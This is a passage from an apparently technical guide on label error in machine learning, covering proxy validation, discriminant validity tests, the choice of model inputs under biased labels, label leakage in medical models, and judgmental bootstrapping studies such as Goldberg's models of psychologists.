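In two of the six applications that Darmon and colleagues list, Meta rejected every candidate proxy. One aimed to estimate how common scams were on a messaging platform. Experts had reviewed about 42,000 accounts out of more than a million, but these came from a review queue full of flagged content. The candidates were a larger-scale human review and two classifiers built on language models. (The team altered the published figures somewhat for confidentiality, so only their relative sizes mean much.)

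The experts found scams in 31.9% of the accounts they reviewed. When the team weighted those accounts to resemble the whole platform, the estimate fell to 3.0%. On the weighted data, the three proxies caught only 17%, 32% and 30% of scams, although the human review had agreed closely with the experts in the unweighted sample. Applying prediction-powered inference without weights would have lowered the human review's estimate from 13.9% to 10.7%, still more than three times the weighted estimate of 3.0%.

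The 3.0% is not reliable either. A small, unusual part of the sample received most of the weight, so the estimate rests on far fewer than 42,000 accounts. The sample was a poor basis for any estimate of prevalence, corrected or not. Meta decided to develop a combination of several proxies instead. In the other rejected application, on advertisement quality, the checks stopped Meta from deploying a personalisation model trained on biased outcomes.

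A proxy can also be useful even if it predicts individual cases poorly. Meta wanted to know whether changes to its products affected non-payment, which takes more than 60 days to become clear. A model's early predictions were poor for individual cases, but over 27 comparisons from 22 experiments, the predicted effects explained 82% of the variation in the effects that Meta later measured, and had the same sign in 23 comparisons. The individual errors had largely averaged out. The team approved the model for judging whether a change helped or hurt, but not for measuring by how much. Darmon's team also proved that correcting an already adequate proxy makes estimates worse, because the correction adds noise.

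### When nobody can verify any cases

For some targets, such as offensiveness or job performance, there may be nothing to check the labels against. The team can then look for indirect evidence by testing whether the labels agree with other measures of the same target, predict later events that the target should influence, and are distinct from things they should not measure.

Measures, like experts, can agree because they share an error. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes a 1959 design that separates the trait from the method by measuring at least two traits in at least two ways. Suppose supervisors' ratings of diligence correlate at 0.7 with their ratings of friendliness, but at only 0.3 with diligence measured from work records. The ratings then probably reflect a general impression of the employee more than diligence.

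In outcome cross-validation, a developer trains a model on one proxy and tests it on other outcomes that specialists consider reasonable measures of the target. The care-management audit and the child-welfare study both did this. Guerdan and colleagues regard good results across several such outcomes as evidence that the proxy is suitable. However, the outcomes need to be varied so that they don't all share the proxy's flaws, and a bad result on one outcome may reflect a flaw in that outcome rather than in the proxy.

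Showing that a label does not measure the wrong thing, known as discriminant validity, is harder. Guerdan's team define it as a lack of correlation with a conceptually distinct outcome, but distinct things are often correlated for reasons that have nothing to do with the label. Depression and anxiety, for example, often occur together. Coston therefore proposes a relative test, in which the model must predict acceptable outcomes better than a forbidden one. It works as follows:

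1. Choose the acceptable outcomes and the forbidden one in advance.
2. Using separate data, convert the model's scores into calibrated probabilities for each outcome in turn.
3. For each person in the test data, calculate how badly the model predicts each outcome, and rank the outcomes from best to worst predicted.
4. Shuffle the ranks within each person many times to see how the forbidden outcome would rank by chance. The model passes if the forbidden outcome ranks significantly worse than that. Testing several models or forbidden outcomes requires a stricter threshold.

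Passing is evidence that the model is not mainly predicting the forbidden outcome. Failing is inconclusive, since the sample may have been too small.

Coston tried this test on a model that used test scores and undergraduate grades to predict law students' first-year grades. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was the worst-predicted outcome for 46% of people, but failed for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91%. A version trained to hide race also failed.

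The result for race is weaker than it looks, because 93% of the people in the data were white. A model with no information about race would, after calibration, give everyone a 93% chance of being white. Its log loss, the measure of error used here, would be 0.07 for every white person, compared with 0.69 for an evenly split outcome such as above-median grades. Race could therefore rank as the best-predicted outcome for most people even if the scores contained no information about it. Measuring how much each prediction improves on a constant guess would be fairer. The concern still seems justified, because AUC does not depend on how common an outcome is, and it was 0.89 for race but only 0.63 for first-year grades.

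Coston also tested COMPAS, the tool for scoring defendants, with rearrest as the acceptable outcome. COMPAS did not pass the test for age (under 25), where a similar objection applies, or for race, where it narrowly missed the threshold (p = 0.0255 against 0.025). Even a pass would not have shown that rearrest is a good measure of crime.

### How large a shared error would change the conclusion

A team that cannot measure a shared error can still ask how much of it the conclusion could withstand. This is a sensitivity analysis. Suppose group A's average label is higher than group B's, and the average shared errors in the two groups are $S_A$ and $S_B$. The true difference is

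$$(\bar L_A - \bar L_B) - (S_A - S_B)$$

An error that is the same in both groups cancels out. The conclusion reverses only if $S_A - S_B$ is larger than the difference in the labels.

Before anyone had carried out the research ideas, reviewers rated the AI ideas 1.17 points higher than the human ideas on expected effectiveness, on a ten-point scale. For that lead to be false, they would have had to overrate the AI ideas by at least 1.17 points more than the human ideas. The follow-up estimated this extra overrating at 1.83 points. For novelty, the lead was 0.87 points and the estimated extra overrating was 1.04. These estimates are too uncertain to establish which group was truly better. An error smaller than 1.17 points would also have been enough to make the original lead in effectiveness statistically insignificant.

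The calculation gives a threshold, but the team still has to judge whether an error that large is plausible, using errors in similar tasks as a guide. For instance, rewording a question changed the share of rule violations by 15 to 20 points for school meals and dogs, so a five-point gap between two groups of photographs might not hold if the wording affected the groups differently. In criminal justice, Fogliato and colleagues developed a way to calculate how much error in the recorded outcome would invalidate conclusions about a model's fairness. Guerdan and colleagues cite this work and call for methods that vary several kinds of bias together.

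If a plausible error could reverse the conclusion, the team needs verified cases from both groups, even if it can get only a few dozen. Carrying out ideas is becoming cheaper in some fields. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) reports that Si and colleagues have since automated this for some experiments on training language models. Published results can also supply verified cases. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) used them to build 1,585 test pairs of ideas with known results. On the pairs from natural language processing, a fine-tuned model with access to past papers picked the more successful idea 64.4% of the time, much more often than human experts did.

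## Choosing which inputs the model may use

A team that finds a shared error in its labels may have nothing better to train on, but it can still limit how much of the error the model learns by restricting the model's inputs. A model can reproduce an error that varies from case to case only if its inputs help to predict that error. When the label is a proxy for the truth, an extra input can improve predictions of the label but worsen predictions of the truth. The usual advice to supply every available input and let training ignore the useless ones is sound when the label is the true target.

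### How an extra input can hurt

Suppose a hospital wants to predict how ill its patients are. Let $S$ be a patient's severity and $Z$ be how readily doctors in the patient's area record illness. $S$ and $Z$ are independent, and each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The doctors' recording habit inflates the patient's past record, $X = S + Z$, and inflates the expert label even more, $L = S + 2Z$.

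A model with both inputs can predict the label with a squared error of 0, because $X + Z = S + 2Z$. But as an estimate of severity, the same prediction is wrong by $2Z$, so its mean squared error is 4.

A model with only the record has to predict the label as a multiple of $X$. The best multiple is the covariance of the label and the record divided by the variance of the record, which is (1 + 2) / (1 + 1) = 1.5. The errors on the label and on severity are then

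$$L - 1.5X = -0.5S + 0.5Z$$

$$S - 1.5X = -0.5S - 1.5Z$$

The average squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 on the label and 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5 on severity. So leaving out the habit makes the model worse at predicting the label but better at predicting severity.

Both models exaggerate the differences in severity between patients so much that guessing the average for every patient would give a lower squared error, of 1. But a hospital that only wants to rank its patients still gains from leaving the habit out, because the predictions then correlate with severity at 0.71 rather than 0.45.

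If two patients have identical records but one lives where doctors record illness more readily, that patient is probably less ill, because it took less illness to produce the same record. The local recording habit should therefore lower the estimate of severity, but it raises the label, so training gives it a positive weight.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) generalised this in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. A developer should leave out an input if, given the other inputs, it is correlated with the label in one direction and with the true target in the other. In the example, when $X$ is fixed, the label $L = X + Z$ rises with the habit $Z$ and the true target $S = X - Z$ falls with it.

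The condition guarantees an improvement in squared error when the input enters the prediction linearly, but leaving an input out can help in other cases too. For linear relationships, their formula for the extra error from including $Z$ reduces to

$$V c\,(c - 2t)$$

where $V$ is the variance that $Z$ still has once the other inputs are known, $c$ is the weight $Z$ gets in predicting the label, and $t$ is the weight it would get in predicting the truth. In the example, $V$ is 0.5, $c$ is 1 and $t$ is −1, which gives 1.5, the difference between 4 and 2.5. Including an input also does harm if $t$ is zero, or if it has the same sign as $c$ but is less than half as large.

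None of this applies when label error is purely random. If the error is unrelated to the inputs, then $c$ equals $t$, so the formula gives $-Vc^2$ and the extra input helps. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove this without assuming linearity. A team whose labellers are careless but unbiased has no need to discard inputs for this reason.

A developer can estimate $c$ from the training data. Estimating $t$ requires the true target, so a developer without a verified subset has to assume the sign and rough size of $t$.

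### Arrests, medical costs and university applications

Courts want to predict offending, but their records contain arrests, which depend on both people's behaviour and how heavily the police patrol their area. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict rearrest, using 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county. One model used age, number of past arrests and whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area, while the other left out the policing of the area. Nobody knows who offended without being caught, so they simulated true offending under a range of assumptions.

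The model without area as an input did better when people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others of the same age with the same record, while the model with it did better when they were sufficiently more likely to offend. The exercise can't settle whether courts should use location, but it shows that defending either choice depends on a belief about how likely these people are to offend. That belief is hard to check with these data because the researchers counted an area as heavily policed if it had disproportionately many arrests, which could also mean that it had more crime.

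For care management, where medical cost stands in for need, the researchers could test their models against a measure of health. They trained two models to predict the next year's costs. One used 150 inputs, including demographics and past costs, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the 128-input model found more high-need patients, meaning those with at least three chronic conditions in the following year. It also selected more Black patients.

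The public data are synthetic, though designed to resemble the original records. The measure of need, a count of diagnoses, may also favour a model built on recorded health. Even so, the result is useful for a team stuck with a poor label. A team that can change the target, as the original auditors did, should probably do that first.

Leaving information out is harder when the input is text. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, studied 1,112 applications to a master's programme. They treated the admissions officers' scores as the truth, then made biased labels by adding points for men and subtracting them for women. They trained models on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a document. An applicant's gender could be predicted almost perfectly from the embeddings (AUC 0.996), so the models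 reproduced the bias. When the bias was largest, averaging 2.5 points each way on a scale from 4 to 20, the models ranked almost no women in the top fifth. Removing names, pronouns and other obvious signs of gender before computing the embeddings lowered the AUC for gender only to 0.81.

The researchers then worked with admissions staff to list 396 features that matter to the decision, such as past courses and work experience, and had language models score each application on them. These features predicted gender only weakly (AUC 0.62). A model that used only these features predicted the original scores better than models that used the embeddings, with or without the features, but it predicted the biased labels worse.

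The test was favourable to the method, because the same admissions office supplied both the list of features and the scores that counted as the truth. A list like this also can't remove a bias linked to a feature on it. When the researchers instead gave extra points to applicants with degrees in economics, business or engineering, the quality of the selected group fell as the bonus grew. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) does support the broader pattern. It reports that label bias made models less fair mainly in datasets whose inputs revealed group membership, and that removing such inputs could reduce the harm.

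### Modelling the label error instead

Leaving an input out wastes information. In the hospital example, severity is exactly $X - Z$, so a model that accounted for how the record was produced could subtract the habit and make no error.

*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) proposes building that knowledge into a Bayesian measurement model, which treats the true target as an unobserved quantity. One formula describes how the target depends on the inputs, and another describes how the label arises from the target and the inputs. The modeller gives each unknown number in the formulas a prior, which is a range of values that seem plausible before looking at the data. Fitting the model narrows those ranges where the data allow.

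The main example from Mikhaeil's team is diabetes. The label was whether people in an American health survey said they had been diagnosed, and the team checked the results against the survey's blood tests. Earlier research had estimated that 29% of uninsured Americans with diabetes were undiagnosed, compared with 16% of insured ones. The crudest correction divides a person's chance of having a diagnosis by the share of cases in their group that are diagnosed. A 10% chance of having a diagnosis then becomes a 10 / 0.71 = 14% chance of having the disease for an uninsured person, and 10 / 0.84 = 12% for an insured one. The team used a more careful version, in which uninsured people have to be more severely ill before they are diagnosed. They assumed that nobody had a false diagnosis.

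Ordinary models classified 85.8% of people correctly, whether or not they used insurance status. The measurement model classified 86.2% correctly, about the same as a model trained on the true values (86.1%). This gain is small, but accuracy is less informative when most people don't have the disease, and the improvement in the predicted risks matters more. Both ordinary models underestimated the risk of diabetes, and including insurance status made the underestimate worse for uninsured people. The measurement model's predicted risks were close to the observed rates for both insured and uninsured people.

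The team also simulated arrests and offending. The measurement model was more accurate than ordinary models with and without neighbourhood at every setting, and nearly as accurate as a model trained on true behaviour. But the researchers had centred the crucial priors on the correct values, which they could not have learned from any amount of arrest data. Arrest data show only a neighbourhood's total effect on arrests, which might come from heavier policing or more offending. Accuracy fell when the researchers moved the priors away from the correct values. Getting the link between neighbourhood and offending wrong also brought back errors that depended on where people lived.

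Both approaches therefore rest on an assumption about the truth. To leave an input out, a developer needs only a rough idea of its relationship with the true target. A measurement model needs actual numbers, but it can use the input and correct the size of the predictions. It looks like the better option for diabetes, where researchers had measured the label error in the same country over roughly the same years. Nobody can measure the label error for crime, so there the measurement model is more useful for showing how far the predictions change under different assumptions. Mikhaeil and colleagues add that the law may forbid the model from using an input it needs, such as race.

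Other kinds of label error need different formulas. For example, *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) models the case where records list every untested patient as healthy, so a negative label is informative only for patients who were tested.

### Inputs that record what the expert already thought

Much of a medical record exists because a doctor suspected something. For example, a doctor who suspects a heart attack may order a test for troponin, a protein that leaks out of damaged heart muscle. The order reflects the doctor's opinion, whatever the result then shows about the patient. A model can correctly learn that patients with an order are more likely to be having a heart attack, but the doctor who placed the order already knows this.

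In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) tested how well a model could perform using almost only records of clinicians' decisions. They used billing data for 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals. The inputs were demographics, details of the admission and the items charged on the first day, such as tests and drugs. They left out test results, vital signs and notes. They compared their models with published ones that had used full records from two hospitals.

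| Outcome | AUC with first-day charges | AUC with full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |

*Behind the paper*, the researchers' own summary, reports an average of about 120 inputs per patient for the billing data and 217,000 for the full records. The researchers suspect that models with full records also get much of their accuracy by "looking over" clinicians' shoulders.

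The comparison makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. The patients and hospitals were different, and demographics and admission details alone accounted for most of the billing models' performance, so much of it might not reflect anyone's suspicions. The gaps are also larger than they look, since for deaths the billing model puts 11% of pairs in the wrong order, about twice the 5% for full records. Even so, the researchers are right to recommend that a model meant to tell doctors something new should at least outperform one that uses only data on what doctors did.

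A model that relies on doctors' actions can also mislead them. Suppose a doctor orders a test for a dangerous condition and rules the condition out when the result is normal. The model may still report a high risk because of the order. If the doctor responds by ordering more tests, those orders no longer indicate what they did in the training data. What an order indicates also varies with the diagnosis. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues found that a model trained on all patients predicted outcomes after heart attacks less well than one trained only on heart-attack patients.

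The problem gets worse when the label is a diagnosis, because a patient whose disease nobody suspected has neither a test order nor a diagnosis. The model then learns to predict that patients without test orders are healthy.

Orders are still good inputs for some purposes. For example, a hospital planning its beds and staff may want a summary of what its doctors collectively expect. When the purpose is less clear, developers can measure how much the orders contribute, as *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* does for the pattern of which blood tests patients had.

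Other inputs contain the answer itself. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) predicted death in hospital using only the diagnosis codes for the same stay, which coders finalise after the patient has left. The AUC was about 0.97, and the most informative codes included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. Of 92 published studies that used the same family of databases to predict events during a hospital stay, 37 included these codes as inputs, although the databases' documentation warns against it. *Label leakage unmasked* reports that some autism screening models received the answers to the questionnaire whose score defined the label, so they only had to learn the scoring rule.

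Checking dates will catch the codes, but *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) warns that excluding information from the future isn't enough. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* points out that starting antibiotics can reveal a case of sepsis. The prescription may come before the label, but the doctor has already made the diagnosis by then.

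### Marks and habits that give away the labeller

Images can contain an expert's opinion too. Doctors often mark the skin around a suspicious mole with ink before removing it. Julia Winkler and colleagues found that this ink raised a neural network's melanoma scores and led it to flag more harmless moles (Healio, *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images*, 2019).

An image may also reveal who labelled it. Suppose two radiologists read scans from similar patients. One reads all the scans from machine A and calls 30% abnormal, while the other reads all the scans from machine B and calls 10% abnormal. A network that can recognise the machine will match the labels better by giving higher scores to scans from machine A. But the machine has nothing to do with disease, so $t$ is zero in the earlier formula and the adjustment only adds error.

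In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained models on hip X-rays from about 9,000 patients. The models identified the scanner almost perfectly, and did better than chance at predicting the technician, the radiologist and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (AUC 0.79).

Badgeley's team trained a fracture model that had an AUC of 0.78 on an ordinary test set. When they chose test cases so that patients with and without fractures were alike in age, recent falls, scanner and other recorded circumstances, the AUC fell to 0.52, which is no better than guessing. The model had apparently learned who tends to have a fracture and how hospitals handle those patients, but not what a fracture looks like. This isn't inevitable, since another group's hip-fracture model kept an AUC of 0.99 when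 Badgeley's team balanced its test set in a similar way, although they had fewer variables to balance.

Developers can crop out ink and text, but the university applications show how much can remain afterwards. Assigning cases to labellers at random does more to keep the model from learning labellers' habits, because the scanner then carries no information about who read the scan. Developers have to do this before labelling starts.

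### A check for each candidate input

The team should first decide when the model will make its prediction and who will use the result. It can then ask these questions about each input.

1. Will the input exist at that moment? Ramadan and colleagues recommend going by the time at which the record system stored a value, since other timestamps can be misleading. Even the flags for conditions "present on admission" come from coders who add them later.

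2. Is the input part of the rule that defines the label, or a consequence of the label? If so, leave it out.

3. Does it exist because someone already suspected the answer? If that person is the intended user, train the model with and without such inputs, and compare both versions with a model that has nothing else.

4. Does it reveal the labeller, the site or a group that labellers may treat differently? Try to predict each of these from the inputs. If that works, test the main model on cases balanced for them.

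5. Could the input affect the label other than through the true target? If not, keep it. If it could, train the model with and without it and compare the two on verified cases. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues note that a subset too small for training may still be large enough for this. If there are no verified cases, write down what seems plausible about the input's relationship with the truth, and simulate the true target under several versions of it, as they did for arrests.

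6. Has anyone measured how the input distorts the label in a similar population? If so, try a measurement model before discarding the input.

The answer to the fifth question depends on which other inputs the model has, so the team should ask it again after each removal.

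## Why a model can be more accurate than the experts it copies

A model trained only on an expert's judgements can predict the truth better than the expert does. Experts make random errors, such as lapses caused by tiredness or boredom. The model's inputs don't predict these errors, so the model mostly doesn't learn them. It learns the expert's usual way of weighing the evidence and applies it identically to every case.

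Psychologists use the term judgmental bootstrapping for replacing experts with a model of their judgements, because the experts seem to lift themselves by their own bootstraps. (The statistical method called bootstrapping, which resamples data, is unrelated.) An expert first judges a set of cases described by numbers, such as test scores. A linear regression then finds the weighted sum of those numbers that comes closest to the expert's judgements, and this sum replaces the expert. No step uses the true outcomes, so the method can be used even where nobody has recorded them. A later section covers large pretrained models that exceed their supervisors, but the source of the extra accuracy is easier to see in these much simpler formulas.

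Fitting the weights reduces the expert's random error much as averaging repeated judgements would. If the errors are independent and equally large, the model's predictions keep, on average, a share of the error variance equal to the number of fitted weights, including the constant, divided by the number of cases. A formula with 11 weights and a constant, fitted to 861 judgements, therefore keeps 12/861, or about 1.4%, of that variance. The expert would have to judge every case about 72 times to get the same reduction by averaging.

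### When the model beats the expert

A linear formula also throws away anything useful that the expert does in a non-linear way. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used an identity called the lens model equation to work out when the benefit of consistency outweighs this loss. It requires two regressions on the same inputs, one predicting the expert's judgements and the other predicting the truth. The equation is

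$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

and its terms are all correlations:

- $r_a$ is the expert's accuracy, the correlation between the judgements and the truth.
- $R_e$ is the correlation between the truth and the formula fitted to it, so it measures how predictable the truth is from these inputs.
- $R_s$ is the correlation between the judgements and the formula fitted to them, so it measures how closely the expert sticks to a linear rule.
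- $G$ is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is 1 if the expert weighs the inputs in the best possible way.
- $C$ is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if the expert uses something valid that a linear formula misses, such as a telling combination of scores.

The equation follows from splitting the judgements and the truth, each scaled to a variance of 1, into a linear part and a remainder. The linear parts have standard deviations of $R_s$ and $R_e$, so they contribute $G R_e R_s$ to the correlation. The remainders contribute the term with $C$. Regression makes each remainder uncorrelated with any weighted sum of the inputs, so there are no other terms.

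Putting the model in the expert's place means keeping only the linear part of the judgements. The model's accuracy is then $r_m = G R_e$, and its advantage over the expert is

$$r_m - r_a = G R_e (1 - R_s) - C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

Rearranging shows that the model wins whenever

$$C < \frac{G R_e}{\sqrt{1-R_e^2}}\sqrt{\frac{1-R_s}{1+R_s}}$$

If the expert's departures from the linear rule are pure noise, $C$ is 0 and the model is more accurate than the expert, as long as the expert has some valid linear knowledge. Goldberg imagined a psychologist on a suicide-prevention line whose predictions correlate at about 0.40 with what callers go on to do, and asked whether anything could raise that to 0.50 without data on outcomes. If $C$ is 0 and $R_s$ is 0.8, a model of the psychologist would raise the correlation to 0.40 / 0.8 = 0.50.

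### Twenty-nine psychologists and 861 patients

Goldberg tested the idea on data that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected from seven American hospitals and clinics. The 861 patients had all taken the MMPI, a personality questionnaire that gives scores on 11 scales. Their clinics had diagnosed about half as psychotic, meaning roughly that they had lost contact with reality, and the rest as neurotic. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists, using only the 11 scores, rated every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings, then compared the formula's results and the psychologist's own ratings with the diagnoses.

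| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Typical model of one psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 |
| Model of that average | 0.33 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Formula fitted to the diagnoses themselves | 0.46 |

The models were more accurate than 86% of the psychologists they copied. When Goldberg fitted them to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons. Some decline is expected, because a formula fitted to 86 judgements keeps about 14% of the random error in them.

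For the typical psychologist, $G$ was 0.68, $R_e$ 0.46, $R_s$ 0.77 and $C$ 0.08. The equation then gives

$$r_a \approx 0.68 \times 0.46 \times 0.77 + 0.08 \times 0.89 \times 0.64 \approx 0.24 + 0.05 = 0.29$$

$$r_m \approx 0.68 \times 0.46 \approx 0.31$$

The first result differs slightly from the reported 0.28 because the inputs are rounded averages over 29 people. With these values, the model is more accurate than the psychologists if $C$ is below about 0.13, so their non-linear knowledge was real but improved their accuracy less than their inconsistency reduced it.

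Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, later identified some of that knowledge. At the time, one strong psychotic symptom was enough for a diagnosis of psychosis. A patient with one very high score and one low score on the psychotic scales was therefore more likely to be psychotic than a patient with two middling scores and the same average. Psychologists who gave this pattern more weight tended to have a higher $C$. Adding this pattern and a similar one for the neurotic scales to the best linear formula raised its correlation with the diagnosis from 0.44 to 0.46 on patients it had not been fitted to. A more flexible model could learn such patterns from the psychologists' ratings, but it would have more parameters and so need more ratings to avoid fitting noise.

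### Averaging the experts instead

Averaging the 29 psychologists' ratings improved accuracy more than modelling a single psychologist did. Modelling the average then reduced accuracy slightly, because averaging had already removed most of the random error, which raised $R_s$ to 0.89, and had made the valid non-linear patterns clearer, which raised $C$ to 0.13. By the equation, the model would have been more accurate than the average only if $C$ had been below 0.09.

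Averaging also removes consistent errors that a model of one psychologist would repeat on every case. If one psychologist always gives too much weight to the depression scale and another always gives too little, their errors cancel out in the average. $G$ accordingly rose from 0.68 to 0.72.

The drawback of averaging is that every psychologist has to judge every new patient. Goldberg suggested averaging when a small gain in accuracy matters a great deal, and otherwise fitting a model to the average, which lowered the correlation by only 0.02 here. A developer who trains one model on labels from many experts uses a version of the second approach. The experts don't all have to label the same cases, because the regression averages over people as well as occasions.

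### Mistakes that the experts share

Neither method came close to 0.46, the correlation for the formula fitted to the diagnoses. The model of the average had almost no random error left, but it reached only 0.33. The difference comes from $G$, because the psychologists as a group weighted the scales wrongly. Goldberg quotes a warning from Cronbach and Gleser's 1965 book on personnel testing that a model of judges will reproduce any misconceptions they share.

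In a 1917 study by Hughes, experts rated 500 ears of corn to predict the size of the crop. Armstrong (2001) recounts in *Judgmental Bootstrapping* that the experts largely agreed with one another, and that a model of a typical expert matched their ratings closely. But the model's predictions had only a small correlation with the actual yield, because the experts gave too much weight to the length of the ear. The mistake was visible in the model's weights. Armstrong reports a similar finding about 15 psychiatrists who predicted which of 40 patients would become violent. Their predictions correlated at 0.49 with how suspicious the patients seemed, but suspiciousness had almost no correlation with actual assaults (−0.03).

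Consistency can make a mistaken rule more harmful, because an inconsistent expert sometimes fails to follow it. In a study of 26,197 Israeli conscripts, interviewers' overall ratings of each man's chance of success predicted later disciplinary offences slightly better than models of the interviewers did (correlations of 0.230 and 0.216). Armstrong attributes this to the interviewers' preference for independent men, which the models applied every time, although independence has no obvious connection with staying out of trouble. Disciplinary offences may also have been a poor measure of success, since the interviewers might reasonably have considered more than discipline.

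Goldberg's study measured accuracy against diagnoses that were themselves judgements, made by staff at each patient's clinic. Ganzach reports that for 469 of the 861 patients, the MMPI results were available when the clinic made its diagnosis. If the staff weighed the scores in the same way as Meehl's psychologists, the two groups would agree partly because of that shared habit, and a model that followed it more consistently than the psychologists would look more accurate.

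Goldberg's results for the separate groups of patients give some reason to worry about this, because the models' advantage is least certain where the diagnosis was most independent of the test. In all three groups whose clinics had the test results, the typical model was more accurate than the typical psychologist. In the three groups whose clinics did not have them, the model was more accurate in the two smaller groups, with 77 and 42 patients, but less accurate in the largest, with 181 (0.13 against 0.20). Six groups are too few to show that the overlap produced the models' advantage, and the groups also differed in other ways.

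### How much the expert's weights matter

In 1971, the psychologist Robyn Dawes took the success of these models as a sign that they capture the essence of an expert's skill. He then tested the idea by replacing the experts' weights with random ones. For *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), an assistant generated 10,000 formulas for each of several prediction tasks. Each input had a random weight, but always in the sensible direction, so that better test results, for example, always raised the predicted grade. Dawes also tried giving every input the same weight.

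| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted to the outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Teachers' later ratings of graduate students, judged by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
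| Values that experimenters had assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

On average, random weights predicted more accurately than the judges in four of the five comparisons and tied in the other. They also beat the models of the judges in three. Equal weights beat those models in all five. They sometimes also beat the formula fitted to the outcomes, because there were too few cases to estimate that formula's weights well.

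Weights matter so little because formulas with quite different weights often rank cases similarly. Suppose the best weights for four uncorrelated inputs are 2, 1, 2 and 1, but a model uses 1, 2, 1 and 2. Its predictions still correlate at 0.8 with the best formula's, and the correlation is usually higher if the inputs tend to rise and fall together, as grades and test scores do. Accuracy depends mostly on choosing the right inputs and knowing whether each one should raise or lower the prediction.

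A model can therefore beat its expert without having learned anything subtle from the expert. When the inputs are a handful of meaningful scores, a developer can check this by comparing the model with one that weights every input equally. If the equal-weight model does as well, the expert labels have added little beyond whether each input should raise or lower the prediction, which the experts could have explained in a short conversation. Developers can't make this comparison for photographs or text, because nobody can say in advance whether a brighter pixel should count for or against a disease. In those tasks the model needs the labels to learn which features are relevant.

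### How large the gain usually is

Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, combined the theory with results from many studies and concluded that modelling an expert improves accuracy slightly under almost any realistic conditions. On this view, people can use the method even where they have no outcomes to check it against. Armstrong's later review broadly supports this. Models were more accurate than the experts' unaided judgement in eight of eleven comparisons, equally accurate in two and less accurate in one, the study of Israeli conscripts.

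*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), one of two larger reviews that measured the gain, covered 259 sets of judgements from 78 papers. Judges' accuracy averaged 0.55, while that of their models, calculated as $G R_e$, averaged 0.64. The models' advantage was larger when the truth was more predictable, when the judges were less consistent or less experienced, and when $C$ was small. It was also larger when researchers gave judges the inputs as numbers than when judges had to find or assess them themselves.

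The difference of 0.09 probably overstates what an organisation would gain from modelling its own experts. Most of the studies were laboratory experiments, often with only two or three inputs, and many participants were novices. Where an experiment did not report $C$, the researchers assumed it was 0, which they think helps explain why the models' advantage looked larger in the laboratory. They also acknowledge that only tests on new cases can establish a model's accuracy, whereas $G R_e$ comes from formulas fitted to the existing cases.

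Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, reviewed only tasks that resembled real decisions and excluded studies in which people received feedback. The review covered 52 tasks from 35 studies, with 1,110 models of individual judges. The models did better than the judges on 42 of the tasks, and the average gain in correlation was 0.07 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.13). The gain was 0.03 for experts (−0.07 to 0.10) and 0.12 for novices (0.03 to 0.20). In the only study that gave experts and novices the same tasks (forecasting temperature and rain), modelling made no difference.

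Kaufmann and Wittmann also report a much larger gain of 0.23, using corrections from *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) that estimate what the correlations would have been without problems such as measurement error. The corrected figure may help explain how people judge, but someone who replaces an expert with a model has to work with the imperfect measurements, so the uncorrected 0.07 is the better guide to the practical benefit. After correction, experts gain slightly more than novices, which reverses the earlier pattern, so the evidence on who benefits most is weak.

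Many of these comparisons favour the model because the judges saw only the information the model had. A psychologist who meets a patient, rather than reading 11 scores, may notice something decisive that nobody recorded. Meehl called such information a "broken leg" cue. Armstrong gives the example of a racehorse with a broken leg. A model based on the horse's past results would still predict that it will do well, but anyone at the track would know better. Armstrong adds that no researcher had found this to be a serious problem in practice, though studies that give people only numbers could hardly have revealed it. It is sensible to let experts overrule the model when they can name a relevant fact that it lacks, and to record how often they are right.

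### Where no outcomes exist

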